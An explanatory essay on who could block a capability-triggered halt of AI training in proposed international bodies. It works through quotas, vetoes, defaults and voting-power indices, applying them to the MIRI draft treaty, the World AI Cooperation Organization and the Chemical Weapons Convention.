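# Who could block a halt: voting power and vetoes in bodies that would rule on AI capability triggers

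## What a trigger body decides and what it means to block it

A capability-triggered halt is an advance agreement to stop or pause the training of AI systems once a system shows a particular dangerous ability. In training, a developer runs a model through very large amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, and the model gains most of its abilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that researchers and campaigners had made since 2023. The dangerous abilities in those proposals include cyberattack, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a system spreads copies of itself.

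A trigger body is an international body that decides whether an AI system has crossed an agreed capability threshold. Its formal decision that a system has done so is called a finding, and a finding starts the halt. Most members would be governments, some with large AI industries, so it matters which of them could block a finding and how many would have to act together to do it.

### Why somebody has to rule

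Many proposals avoid part of the difficulty by regulating computation instead of ability. A regulator can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and set a limit. The limits in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed run from 10²¹ FLOP, from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation, so even a numerical limit has to be revised, and some members may want to block a revision. Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for reviews as often as every couple of months.

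Thresholds of ability are harder still. The usual evidence is an evaluation, which tests what a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science. Rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every way a system might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

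It is also hard to certify that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. A pass, which ought to trigger a halt, is therefore harder to interpret than a fail. Righetti proposes tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Without tests of that quality, members of a trigger body could honestly disagree about the same scores, and a government that wanted training to continue would have respectable reasons for voting no.

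### Finding, ordering and lifting

A halt involves three decisions, and a treaty can put each of them under a different rule.

Whether a system has crossed a threshold is, on its face, a question of fact, which a treaty might give to scientists. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, describes a group of designs modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose motto is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". A panel like that could report that a system had crossed a threshold, but telling anyone to stop would be outside its role. Maas and Villalobos doubt that even the reporting would be easy, because without decisive evidence about the risks of AI, the panel might provoke disagreement among researchers instead of resolving it.

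Ordering the halt is a political decision. A treaty can make the halt follow automatically from the finding, or it can require a second vote, perhaps by ministers. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. To judge that, the institutes would have to assess what a model can do and decide how much risk to bear, so they would in effect be making both decisions.

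Lifting the halt gets less attention. In another of the proposals under review, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist, so somebody would have to decide that they do.

When a halt needs both a finding and an order, opponents can stop it by blocking whichever is easier. Letting a scientific panel decide by simple majority achieves little if a council must then order the halt by consensus. If the finding triggers the halt automatically, there is no order to block, but governments have a strong reason to fight over who sits on the panel.

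### The position in December 2026

There are many proposals, some of them detailed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, has drafted the text of an agreement, and China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization. Existing arrangements are much weaker than the proposed ones. Scholefield and colleagues list several, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. None of these gives an international body the power to stop a training run, and many researchers object that such efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

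In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (the American text calls it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term) and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on keeping it under human control. China's official account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global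 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that another meeting was planned in Miami in mid-December. By 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The incident channel could one day carry evidence to a trigger body, but as the two governments have described it, it involves no vote and no power over training.

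### The vocabulary, with three members

Voting theory describes a body by its members and a rule that determines which combinations of yes votes pass a motion. The quota is the number or weight of yes votes that a motion needs. A winning coalition is a set of members whose yes votes are enough to pass a motion. A blocking coalition is a set of members who can together stop a motion by withholding their yes votes.

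Suppose three members, A, B and C, vote on whether a system has crossed the threshold. Each votes yes or no, so there are eight possible combinations of votes. The table gives the result of each combination under four rules. "2-1-1", for example, means A has two votes and the others have one each.

| Row | A | B | C | 1-1-1, quota 2 | 2-1-1, quota 3 | 3-1-1, quota 3 | 2-2-1, quota 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
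| 1 | yes | yes | yes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 4 | yes | no | no | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| 6 | no | yes | no | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 7 | no | no | yes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 8 | no | no | no | fails | fails | fails | fails |

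If each member has one vote and the quota is two, any two members can pass or block the motion, but no single member can do either.

If A gets a second vote and the quota rises to three, the motion passes only in rows 1 to 3. A votes yes in all three rows, so A has a veto, the ability to block a decision alone. A still cannot pass a motion alone, because B and C can block it by both voting no (row 4).

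Under 3-1-1, the result follows A's vote in every row. A is a dictator, a member who can pass or block any decision alone. B and C are dummies, members whose votes can never change the result.

A small state should study the last column before signing. C holds one of the five votes but has no influence on the result. Rows 1 and 2 differ only in C's vote, as do rows 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, and the result is the same within each pair. A member whose vote never changes the result, like C, is called a dummy. A and B, with two votes each, both have a veto. A swing is a case in which one member changes the result by changing its vote. C has no swings, and the two standard measures of voting power, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices, are both based on swings.

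### How much weight it takes to block

The same reasoning gives a general rule for weighted votes. Let the weights of all members add up to 1, and let a motion pass if the yes votes weigh at least *q*, the quota. If a coalition of weight *w* withholds its support, everyone else together can supply at most 1 − *w*. The motion must fail when that is too little:

1 − *w* < *q*, which is the same as *w* > 1 − *q*.

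So a coalition can block if its weight exceeds 1 − *q*. In the 2-1-1 case the quota is three votes of four, so *q* is 0.75 and blocking takes more than 0.25. A has 0.5 and can block alone, but B can't because it has exactly 0.25. At a quota of two-thirds, a coalition needs more than a third of the weight to block. At a quota of 0.85, a single member with 0.16 has a veto, and at a quota of 1, every member with any weight has one.

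The wording of the threshold can affect whether a member has a veto. A member with exactly one third of the votes can block a decision if the treaty requires "more than two-thirds", but not if it requires "at least two-thirds", because the other members hold exactly two-thirds.

A higher quota guards against a hasty finding, but it lowers the voting weight needed to block one by the same amount. Raising the quota from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the weight that opponents must exceed, from 0.4 to 0.2.

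### A body of twelve

To compare voting rules, this section uses an invented body of twelve members: the United States, China and ten other states, left unnamed so that the arithmetic does not depend on who they are. With one vote each, the number of members needed to block a decision by withholding their votes is 13 minus the quota. Blocking therefore takes six members under a simple majority of seven, five under a two-thirds quota of eight, four under a three-quarters quota of nine, and one under consensus.

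Maas and Villalobos list the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open questions about new AI institutions. In the twelve-member example, one reluctant government can block a decision under consensus, but it takes six to block one under simple majority.

At a quota of eight, the United States and China can block a finding only if at least three of the other ten states join them. If the treaty gives each of the two a veto, either can block a finding alone. Any five of the other ten can still block one too, because a finding also needs at least six of their votes.

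### What happens if the body does nothing

So far, blocking has meant preventing a halt. This is right only if training continues by default, meaning when the body reaches no decision. A treaty can make either continuing or halting the default.

Suppose again that the body has twelve members with one vote each and a quota of eight. If training continues unless the body makes a finding, a halt needs eight votes, and any five members can block it. If training above some level instead needs the body's clearance, any five members can impose a halt by withholding their votes. The number of members needed for a halt falls from eight to five, although the membership, weights and quota are the same.

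The default also determines what a veto protects. If training continues by default, a United States veto can protect it even when the other eleven members vote for a halt. If training needs clearance, the United States can use the same veto to block clearance and keep the halt in place. The veto would then be almost useless to an American government that wanted its companies to proceed, because it would still need seven other yes votes.

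Proposals also differ on who must prove what. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". This burden of proof affects how members weigh the evidence, while the default determines what happens if they still disagree afterwards. A burden on developers fits naturally with a default against training, because a treaty that required them to prove safety but let training proceed whenever the vote was split would lose much of the protection that requirement offered.

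Before a finding, inaction lets training continue, but once a halt is in force, inaction normally keeps it in force. A member with a veto over lifting the halt can then prolong it against everyone else's wishes. A government that foresees this has a reason to vote against the finding even if it thinks the danger is real. An expiry date would ease that worry. If the halt lapses after six months unless eight members renew it, any five can end it by refusing to renew it, which may be too few if the danger has not passed.

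### On paper and in fact

All these counts come from the rules alone. Political scientists call this a priori power, and use the term a posteriori power when the calculation also includes alliances, past votes or preferences. The two can differ a lot. If four of the ten other states always vote with the United States, the five together can block any decision at a quota of eight, although the treaty doesn't mention such a bloc. A small state under a consensus rule has a full veto on paper, but it may never dare to use it if it depends on one large member for both its chips and its security.

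A government can also block a halt outside the vote. Suppose that the United States and China have no veto and lose by ten votes to two. The halt would formally begin, but the data centres that matter most may well be in those two countries, under their own laws and police, and either government could refuse to shut them down. Either could also have stayed out of the treaty, which is a real possibility given that Trump opposed global regulation when he was in Shenzhen.

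## Reading who can block from the text of a draft agreement

Few treaties have an article that lists who can block a decision. The majority may be in the article on the council, the attendance rule a paragraph later, and the default in a clause about how long an order lasts. A reader has to collect these pieces and then do some arithmetic:

1. List who votes, and how many votes each has.
2. Find the denominator. The majority may be a fraction of all members, of those present, or of those who actually vote.
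3. Multiply the denominator by the fraction and round up. The result is the quota.
4. Note the default.
5. List the smallest blocking coalitions. If each member has one vote, their size is the number of votes available, minus the quota, plus one.

Listing the voters takes some care because members don't always have one vote each. Treaties typically give each member state one vote, according to *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024), but the main exceptions are for regional economic organisations. The European Union, for instance, can often cast the votes of all its member states, currently 27. In a body with 60 votes and a quota of 40, that would give the EU a veto, because the other members have only 33 votes between them. Some proposals, such as an "Intelsat for AGI" modelled on the old satellite consortium, also give members different voting weights.

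Readers make more mistakes with the denominator, the number of members used to calculate the threshold. Suppose that in the twelve-member example two members stay away, three attend but abstain, and seven vote. If the agreement requires two-thirds of all members, the motion needs eight votes and fails even if all seven vote yes. If it requires two-thirds of members present, the motion needs seven votes (two-thirds of ten, rounded up), so any one of the seven can block it. If it requires two-thirds of members present and voting, the motion needs five votes (two-thirds of seven, rounded up), so blocking it takes three no votes.

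### The MIRI draft: two members, several vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text written for MIRI. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council would set policy, and a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would do the daily work. Under Article IV, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft has no vote called a finding, and this power is the nearest equivalent.

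Only the United States and China would vote on the Council at first. The Council could invite other parties to join a debate, but not to vote. Even if all ten other states in the twelve-member example signed this agreement, together they could not block a Council decision.

Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions, so the quota is two votes out of two, and a proposal without consensus fails. The article also gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. The United States and China can therefore each block alone, but the effect of blocking depends on the default outcome for each kind of decision.

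| Decision | If nobody takes it | What the United States or China can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors approve a monitored run | The run does not start | Prevent the run |
| The technical body orders a run to pause | The run continues | Veto the pause |
| The technical body lets a paused run resume | The pause continues | Prolong the pause |
| The technical body exempts a run from the upper limit | The ban applies | Keep the ban |
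| The Council extends an urgent change past thirty days | The old rule returns | End the change |

The first two rows have opposite effects. Before a run above 10²² FLOP can start, inspectors from both countries must be at the training site and approve it in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. If an American company wanted to train a model at 10²³ FLOP in Texas, the Chinese inspectors could stop it by refusing to sign. The United States could not veto that refusal, because the inspectors act for their own government and not for the technical body.

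Suppose instead that the inspectors sign, and after a month the model proves alarmingly capable of cyberattack. Article IV gives them no stated power to withdraw their approval. The technical body can order a pause, but the United States can veto the order and continue the run. China alone could have prevented the run, but it cannot end it if the United States objects. It could retaliate by refusing every later American run above 10²² FLOP, and the United States could do the same to Chinese runs. That threat might discourage a government from vetoing a well-founded pause, but carrying it out might halt monitored training in both countries over a dispute about one model.

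One paragraph of Article III gives the Council a veto over the technical body's "recommendations", and another gives each member a veto over that body's "decisions". The table follows the second, which is broader and more specific about who holds the veto. A government that wanted a pause to stand could argue that the first applies and that a pause order can't be vetoed because it is more than a recommendation. A final text should settle this, since the power to stop a run already under way depends on it.

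If delay would be a security risk, the Director-General can also act without waiting for the Council and immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Director-General could therefore cut the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP without a vote, but keeping the cut beyond thirty days would take both of the Council's two votes, so either government could end it by not agreeing.

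An urgent change may not last even the thirty days. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the technical body's rapid decisions must survive a veto by any Council member, which suggests that a government could strike down an urgent change on the day it took effect. The two governments also have to agree on who becomes Director-General, for a four-year term. If either government blocks every candidate, the office is empty and nobody can use its urgent powers. Once someone is in office, if recall counts as a proactive decision, the consensus rule lets either government stop the other from dismissing the Director-General.

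### Adding members to a council that needs consensus

Scher and colleagues expect the Council to grow, perhaps to include other states with power over AI development, and leave its eventual membership to negotiation. They also point out that an agreement is easiest to adapt when few parties have to consent to a change. If every member decides independently and has the same probability *p* of agreeing, the chance of consensus among *n* members is *p*ⁿ, so each extra member multiplies that chance by *p*.

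| Council members | Possible combinations of votes | Chance of consensus if *p* = 0.5 | Chance of consensus if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 59% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.02% | 28% |

In each row, the only combination of votes that passes is a unanimous yes. Real governments do not decide independently. A close American ally on the Council would usually vote as the United States does, so adding it would reduce the chance of a decision by less than the table indicates.

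The last column also gives the chance that a pause order survives if each member has a 10% chance of vetoing it. Two members would block about one order in five, and five members would block about two in five. New members would not get a matching power to stop training before it starts, because Article IV gives the inspectors' veto to the United States and China by name. They could block exemptions and prolong a pause already in force, but each new Council member could also veto an order to pause a run in progress.

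A majority rule makes decisions harder to block. Article XIV of the draft treaty accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let a technical secretariat change definitions and methods of implementation with a majority vote of the Executive Council. If that means three votes on a council of five, and each member is 90% likely to agree, the chance of approval is 99%, compared with 59% under consensus. But the United States and China would lose their vetoes and might not sign on those terms.

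### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its aims include international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026).

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described its voting rule in Article 7. The Council, in which all member states sit, decides by consensus. If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a motion needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend to form a quorum.

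Under the fallback, one objector cannot block a decision permanently but might delay it. Somebody has to judge when the Council has exhausted every effort, and according to Magliveras the agreement gives no details of the chairperson's powers. A government in the minority could keep asking for more talks until the Council's rules of procedure settled the matter.

Two-thirds of 29 members is 19.33, so 20 have to attend. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, two-thirds is 13.33, so a motion needs 14 votes. If all 29 vote, it needs 20. Magliveras writes that any 13 members could carry a decision, but 13 out of 20 is only 65%, so this looks like a rounding error. Fewer than 14 votes could be enough only if some members present abstained.

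Magliveras also worries about the organization's early days, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members the quorum is two, and Magliveras warns that one vote in favour could then be enough to pass a motion. With two members present, this can happen only if one abstains, because abstentions don't count as votes. If both vote, two-thirds of two is 1.33, so a motion needs both votes and either member can block it. When all three members vote, it takes two votes to pass a motion and two to block it.

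This case could soon arise. By early November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). On 18 November Russia's government published its decision to accept the agreement, and its foreign ministry was to notify China, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). After Russia, one more ratification would bring the total to three. China and Russia could then hold a valid session and pass decisions without the third member. A fourth member would raise the quorum to three, and the two could no longer do so alone.

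The 38 founding members are countries that have signed, but each must still ratify before it gets a vote. The table gives figures for three members, the original 29 and all 38, assuming that no attending member abstains.

| Members | Quorum for a session | Votes to pass, bare quorum | Votes to block, bare quorum | Votes to pass, all voting | Votes to block, all voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
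| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 26 | 13 |

Opponents can also block a decision by staying away. If 13 of the 38 members are absent, the remaining 25 are too few for a valid session. When attendance is at the minimum, one member might block the decision by walking out, although it would take nine no votes to defeat the motion. Whether a walkout works depends on when the chair has to count attendance, which is again a matter for the rules of procedure.

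The organization could not halt a training run at present. Magliveras lists functions such as matching supply with demand among members, building skills, sharing open-source technology and aligning technical standards, all in the civilian field. Magliveras thinks the organization could in time produce binding rules on AI. The Council might then agree on a definition of a dangerous capability, but it would still need a new power to order anyone to stop.

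### Governments outside the agreement

The United States has not joined the organization. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the first signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. As a non-member, the United States has no vote and cannot be part of a blocking coalition. It also has no duty to comply, since a treaty does not bind a state without its consent.

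Suppose the organization gained the power to halt training, all 38 founding members joined, and 26 of them voted for a halt. Chinese companies would have to stop, while American companies could continue because the United States is not a member. If China foresaw this, it would have a strong reason to look for the twelve partners it needs to block the halt. The absence of the United States would then make a halt harder to pass.

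Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are guesses about a fast-moving industry, but on either figure a halt without the leading developers would buy only limited time.

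Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, parties would deny non-parties access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. They could then impose sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt a dangerous project. This pressure might work on a country that has to import its chips, but it would be much less convincing against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement is viable without both countries.

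Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its political status makes ordinary membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and open its sites to inspectors, as it already does for nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan would then have obligations under the agreement but no vote on them.

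A member of the World AI Cooperation Organization can also withdraw by giving at least a year's notice, according to Magliveras. Under similar terms, a government that lost a vote could not escape a six-month halt by withdrawing, but it could escape the later part of a three-year halt.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: a power to pause without a voting rule

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers whose training runs exceed a computation limit would need close oversight, including audits of their models, security and management. A network of national safety institutes would supervise the audits and could order a pause. The recommendation gives no rule for voting on a pause, so a reader can't get past the first of the five steps.

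The phrase "a network with authority to pause" fits four readings, which differ in who could block a pause. Suppose ten institutes take part. If any one of them can order a pause, nobody can block it. If a pause needs a two-thirds vote, seven must agree, so four can block it. If it needs consensus, one can block it. If each institute has authority only over developers in its own country, the American institute could pause an American company, and the other nine could neither pause that company nor stop the American institute from doing so.

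What happens by default, if no decision is reached, is also uncertain. A power to pause suggests that training continues until the network acts, but a compulsory audit could mean that training has to wait until the auditors are satisfied. If the institutes disagreed about an audit, the developer could continue training under the first reading but would have to stop under the second.

It also matters whether the institutes vote on their own expert judgment or on instructions from their governments, because in the second case the governments hold the votes. A proposal meant to win support for an idea can reasonably leave these points open, and negotiators may prefer to settle them late. Until they do, nobody can tell how hard the treaty would be to block.

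### The Chemical Weapons Convention: a vote to stop instead of a vote to start

All the voting rules so far require votes to start something, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires votes to stop a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspect site. Any member state can request one if it suspects another of breaking the Convention. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the Convention's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours. The Council can stop it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope.

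Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, because three-quarters of the Council's 41 members is 30.75. Any 11 members can therefore save an inspection by not voting to stop it. The state that requested the inspection and the state under suspicion do not take part in the decision, so if both sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote. If "all its members" still means 41, the quota stays at 31 and nine members can save the inspection. If it means the 39 who can vote, the quota falls to 30 and saving the inspection takes ten.

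The same Council decides most matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, or 28 votes. If a challenge inspection needed that majority to go ahead, 14 members could prevent it, whereas under the reversed rule 31 members must vote to stop it.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled the challenge inspections in their draft on this mechanism, but Article III has the Council approve them. If that approval counts as a proactive decision, it needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres, whereas a suspect state has no vote under the Convention. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's independent intelligence gathering, which could still give the other side information if an inspection is blocked.

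A trigger body could use the reversed vote. In the twelve-member example, a scientific panel might make a provisional finding that took effect unless three-quarters of the members rejected it. Opponents would then need nine votes to stop a halt, instead of five under a two-thirds quota. The United States and China could not stop the halt without seven of the other ten states, and any four members could keep it in force.

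This would give much more power to the panel and to whoever can bring a case to it. A government could use a weak accusation to hold up a rival's most advanced project, and would need only three allies to keep the halt going. Governments may tolerate that risk for an inspection, which lasts days, but refuse it for a halt that could delay their companies' work by months. The Convention offers little evidence on how governments would behave, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

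A time limit would reduce the risk of abuse. If the provisional finding lapsed after thirty days unless eight of the twelve members renewed it, opponents would need nine votes to end the halt during the first month, but only five to block its renewal.

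## Calculating the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices

A list of the smallest blocking coalitions shows only who can stop a finding. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices measure how often one member's vote would matter, and how much voting power the other members lose when a treaty gives two members a veto. The two indices can give very different figures for the same member, especially one with a veto or a large block of votes.

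### The Banzhaf measure and the Banzhaf index

Take one member of a body with *n* members. Each of the others can vote yes or no, so together they can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. Let η (eta) be the number of those ways in which the member has a swing. The absolute Banzhaf measure, ψ (psi), is

ψ = η / 2ⁿ⁻¹

If all the other members voted by tossing a coin, ψ would be the probability that this member's vote decided the result.

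In the three-member body with votes of 2-1-1 and a quota of three, B and C can vote in four ways. If at least one of them votes yes, A decides the result. If both vote no, the motion fails whatever A does. A therefore has a swing in three of the four cases, and its ψ is 75%. B has a swing only when A votes yes and C votes no, which is one case in four, so its ψ is 25%, and C's is the same.

These figures add up to 125%, which is no mistake, because two members can both have a swing in the same vote. To turn them into shares, divide each member's swings by the total for all members:

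β = η / (sum of η over all members)

This is the normalised Banzhaf index, β (beta). A has three of the five swings, or 60%, and B and C have 20% each.

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose published the absolute measure in 1946, nineteen years before the American lawyer John Banzhaf independently developed much the same idea. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes how scholars forgot Penrose's paper and reinvented its contents several times. Penrose started with a member's probability of success, which is how often the result goes the way the member voted. Even a dummy succeeds half the time by luck. Penrose's measure removes the luck by doubling the probability of success and subtracting one. For A the probability is 87.5%, and 2 × 0.875 − 1 gives 0.75 again.

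People often call β "the Banzhaf index", which causes trouble when they compare two treaties. In *A Priori Voting Power* (2003), Felsenthal and Machover warn that β can compare members only under the same rule, because it is a share of a total that changes with the rule. A member's β can even fall when its power rises. In one of their examples, the largest of seven members takes over a small member's vote. Its ψ rises from 51.6% to 53.1%, but its β falls from 47.8% to 47.2% because some of the remaining members gain power too.

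### The Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed their index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their model, members vote yes one at a time in a random order, and the member whose vote brings the total to the quota is pivotal. A member's index, φ (phi), is the share of all possible orderings in which that member is pivotal.

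The members of a three-member body can be ordered in six ways. With votes of 2-1-1 and a quota of three, B is pivotal in ABC, C is pivotal in ACB, and A is pivotal in BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. A's Shapley–Shubik index is therefore four sixths, or 66.7%, and B's and C's are 16.7% each.

Listing orderings soon becomes hopeless, since twelve members have 479,001,600 of them. The formula gets the same answer from the swings:

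φ = sum, over all the member's swings, of *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!

Here *s* is the number of other members who vote yes in that swing, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The *s* members can be ordered in *s*! ways before the pivotal member, the remaining *n* − *s* − 1 can be ordered in (*n* − *s* − 1)! ways after it, and there are *n*! orderings in all. A has two swings with one other yes vote, each adding 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, and one swing with two other yes votes, adding 2! × 0! / 3! = 2/6 (0! counts as 1). The total is again four sixths.

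### The twelve-member example under two rules

Suppose a finding needs eight of the twelve votes and nobody has a veto (the eight-vote rule). A member has a swing when exactly seven of the other eleven vote yes. This happens in 11! / (7! × 4!) = 330 of the 2,048 ways the eleven can vote, so every member's ψ is 16.1%. All twelve have the same number of swings, so each has a β of one twelfth, or 8.3%. Each member's Shapley–Shubik index is also 8.3%, because the eighth member in line is always pivotal and each member is eighth in one twelfth of the orderings.

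Now suppose the eight votes must include those of the United States and China. Under this two-veto rule, a finding also needs votes from at least six of the other ten states.

The United States has a swing whenever China and six or more of the ten vote yes. There are 210 ways to choose six of the ten, 120 to choose seven, 45 to choose eight, 10 to choose nine and one to choose all ten, for a total of 386 swings. China also has 386. Each of the other ten states has a swing only if the United States, China and exactly five of the remaining nine vote yes, which can happen in 126 ways. All members together have 2 × 386 + 10 × 126 = 2,032 swings. The United States and China therefore each have a β of 386/2,032, or 19.0%, and every other state has 126/2,032, or 6.2%.

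The Shapley–Shubik index is easiest to calculate first for one of the ten. Each of its 126 swings has seven other yes votes, so its index is 126 × 7! × 4! / 12!, or 3.2%. The ten together have 31.8%, which leaves 68.2% for the United States and China, or 34.1% each. A direct count confirms this. The United States is pivotal if it is eighth or later in the voting order and China is ahead of it. In eighth place it has seven of the eleven others ahead, so the chance that China is among them is 7/11. In ninth place the chance is 8/11, and so on up to 11/11 in last place. The United States is equally likely to be in any of the twelve places, so its index is (7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11) / (11 × 12), which is 34.1%.

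### Power to act, to prevent and to initiate

The Banzhaf measure counts a swing whether it stops a finding that would otherwise pass or carries one that would otherwise fail, though a government would value these two abilities very differently. The sociologist James Coleman separated them in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968).

Let ω (omega) be the number of winning coalitions. Coleman's three quantities are then:

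- the body's power to act, ω / 2ⁿ, the share of all vote combinations that pass
- a member's power to prevent action, η / ω, the share of passing combinations that would fail if the member changed its yes to no
- a member's power to initiate action, η / (2ⁿ − ω), the share of failing combinations that would pass if the member changed its no to yes

The twelve members can vote in 4,096 ways. Of these, 495 have eight yes votes, 220 have nine, 66 have ten, 12 have eleven and one has twelve. The eight-vote rule therefore gives 794 winning coalitions, so the power to act is 19.4%. Under the two-veto rule, the United States and China must both vote yes, which reduces the winning coalitions to 386 and the power to act to 9.4%.

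| Measure | Eight-vote rule: every member | Two-veto rule: United States or China | Two-veto rule: each other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings out of 2,048 | 330 | 386 | 126 |
| Absolute Banzhaf measure | 16.1% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 8.3% | 19.0% | 6.2% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 8.3% | 34.1% | 3.2% |
| Power to prevent | 41.6% | 100% | 32.6% |
| Power to initiate | 10.0% | 10.4% | 3.4% |

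Under the two-veto rule, the absolute and normalised Banzhaf figures are nearly equal only because the total number of swings, 2,032, happens to be close to 2,048, the divisor used for the absolute index.

A veto more than doubles the United States' normalised index, from 8.3% to 19.0%, but raises its absolute measure much less, from 16.1% to 18.8%. The gain is almost entirely in the power to prevent. The United States' power to initiate hardly changes, because it still needs China and six other states before its own yes can carry a finding. The other ten states lose about two thirds of their power to initiate, which is the main reason a small state that fears an AI disaster more than a halt should object to the vetoes.

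The 9.4% figure counts every combination of votes equally, including many that no real set of governments would produce, so it does not predict how often the body would make a finding. It is useful for comparison. For example, adding the two vetoes eliminates more than half of the combinations that would have passed.

### Why the two indices disagree

*Voting Power* (Das and Rezek, 2018) argues that each standard index is the probability that a member is critical to the result, under different assumptions about how members vote. The Banzhaf measure gives every combination of votes equal weight, as if members voted independently. The Shapley–Shubik index gives every ordering of members equal weight, so swings count for more when very few or very many of the others vote yes.

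The table breaks down the 386 American swings under the two-veto rule. China votes yes in all of them.

| Other states voting yes, out of ten | American swings | Share of the Banzhaf count | Share of the Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 210 | 54.4% | 15.6% |
| 7 | 120 | 31.1% | 17.8% |
| 8 | 45 | 11.7% | 20.0% |
| 9 | 10 | 2.6% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% | 24.4% |

In the last row, all eleven other members vote for a finding and the United States can block it alone. This is only one of its 386 swings in the Banzhaf count, but it supplies nearly a quarter of its Shapley–Shubik index. An ordinary state has a swing only when exactly seven others vote yes, and each of those swings carries little weight in the Shapley–Shubik formula.

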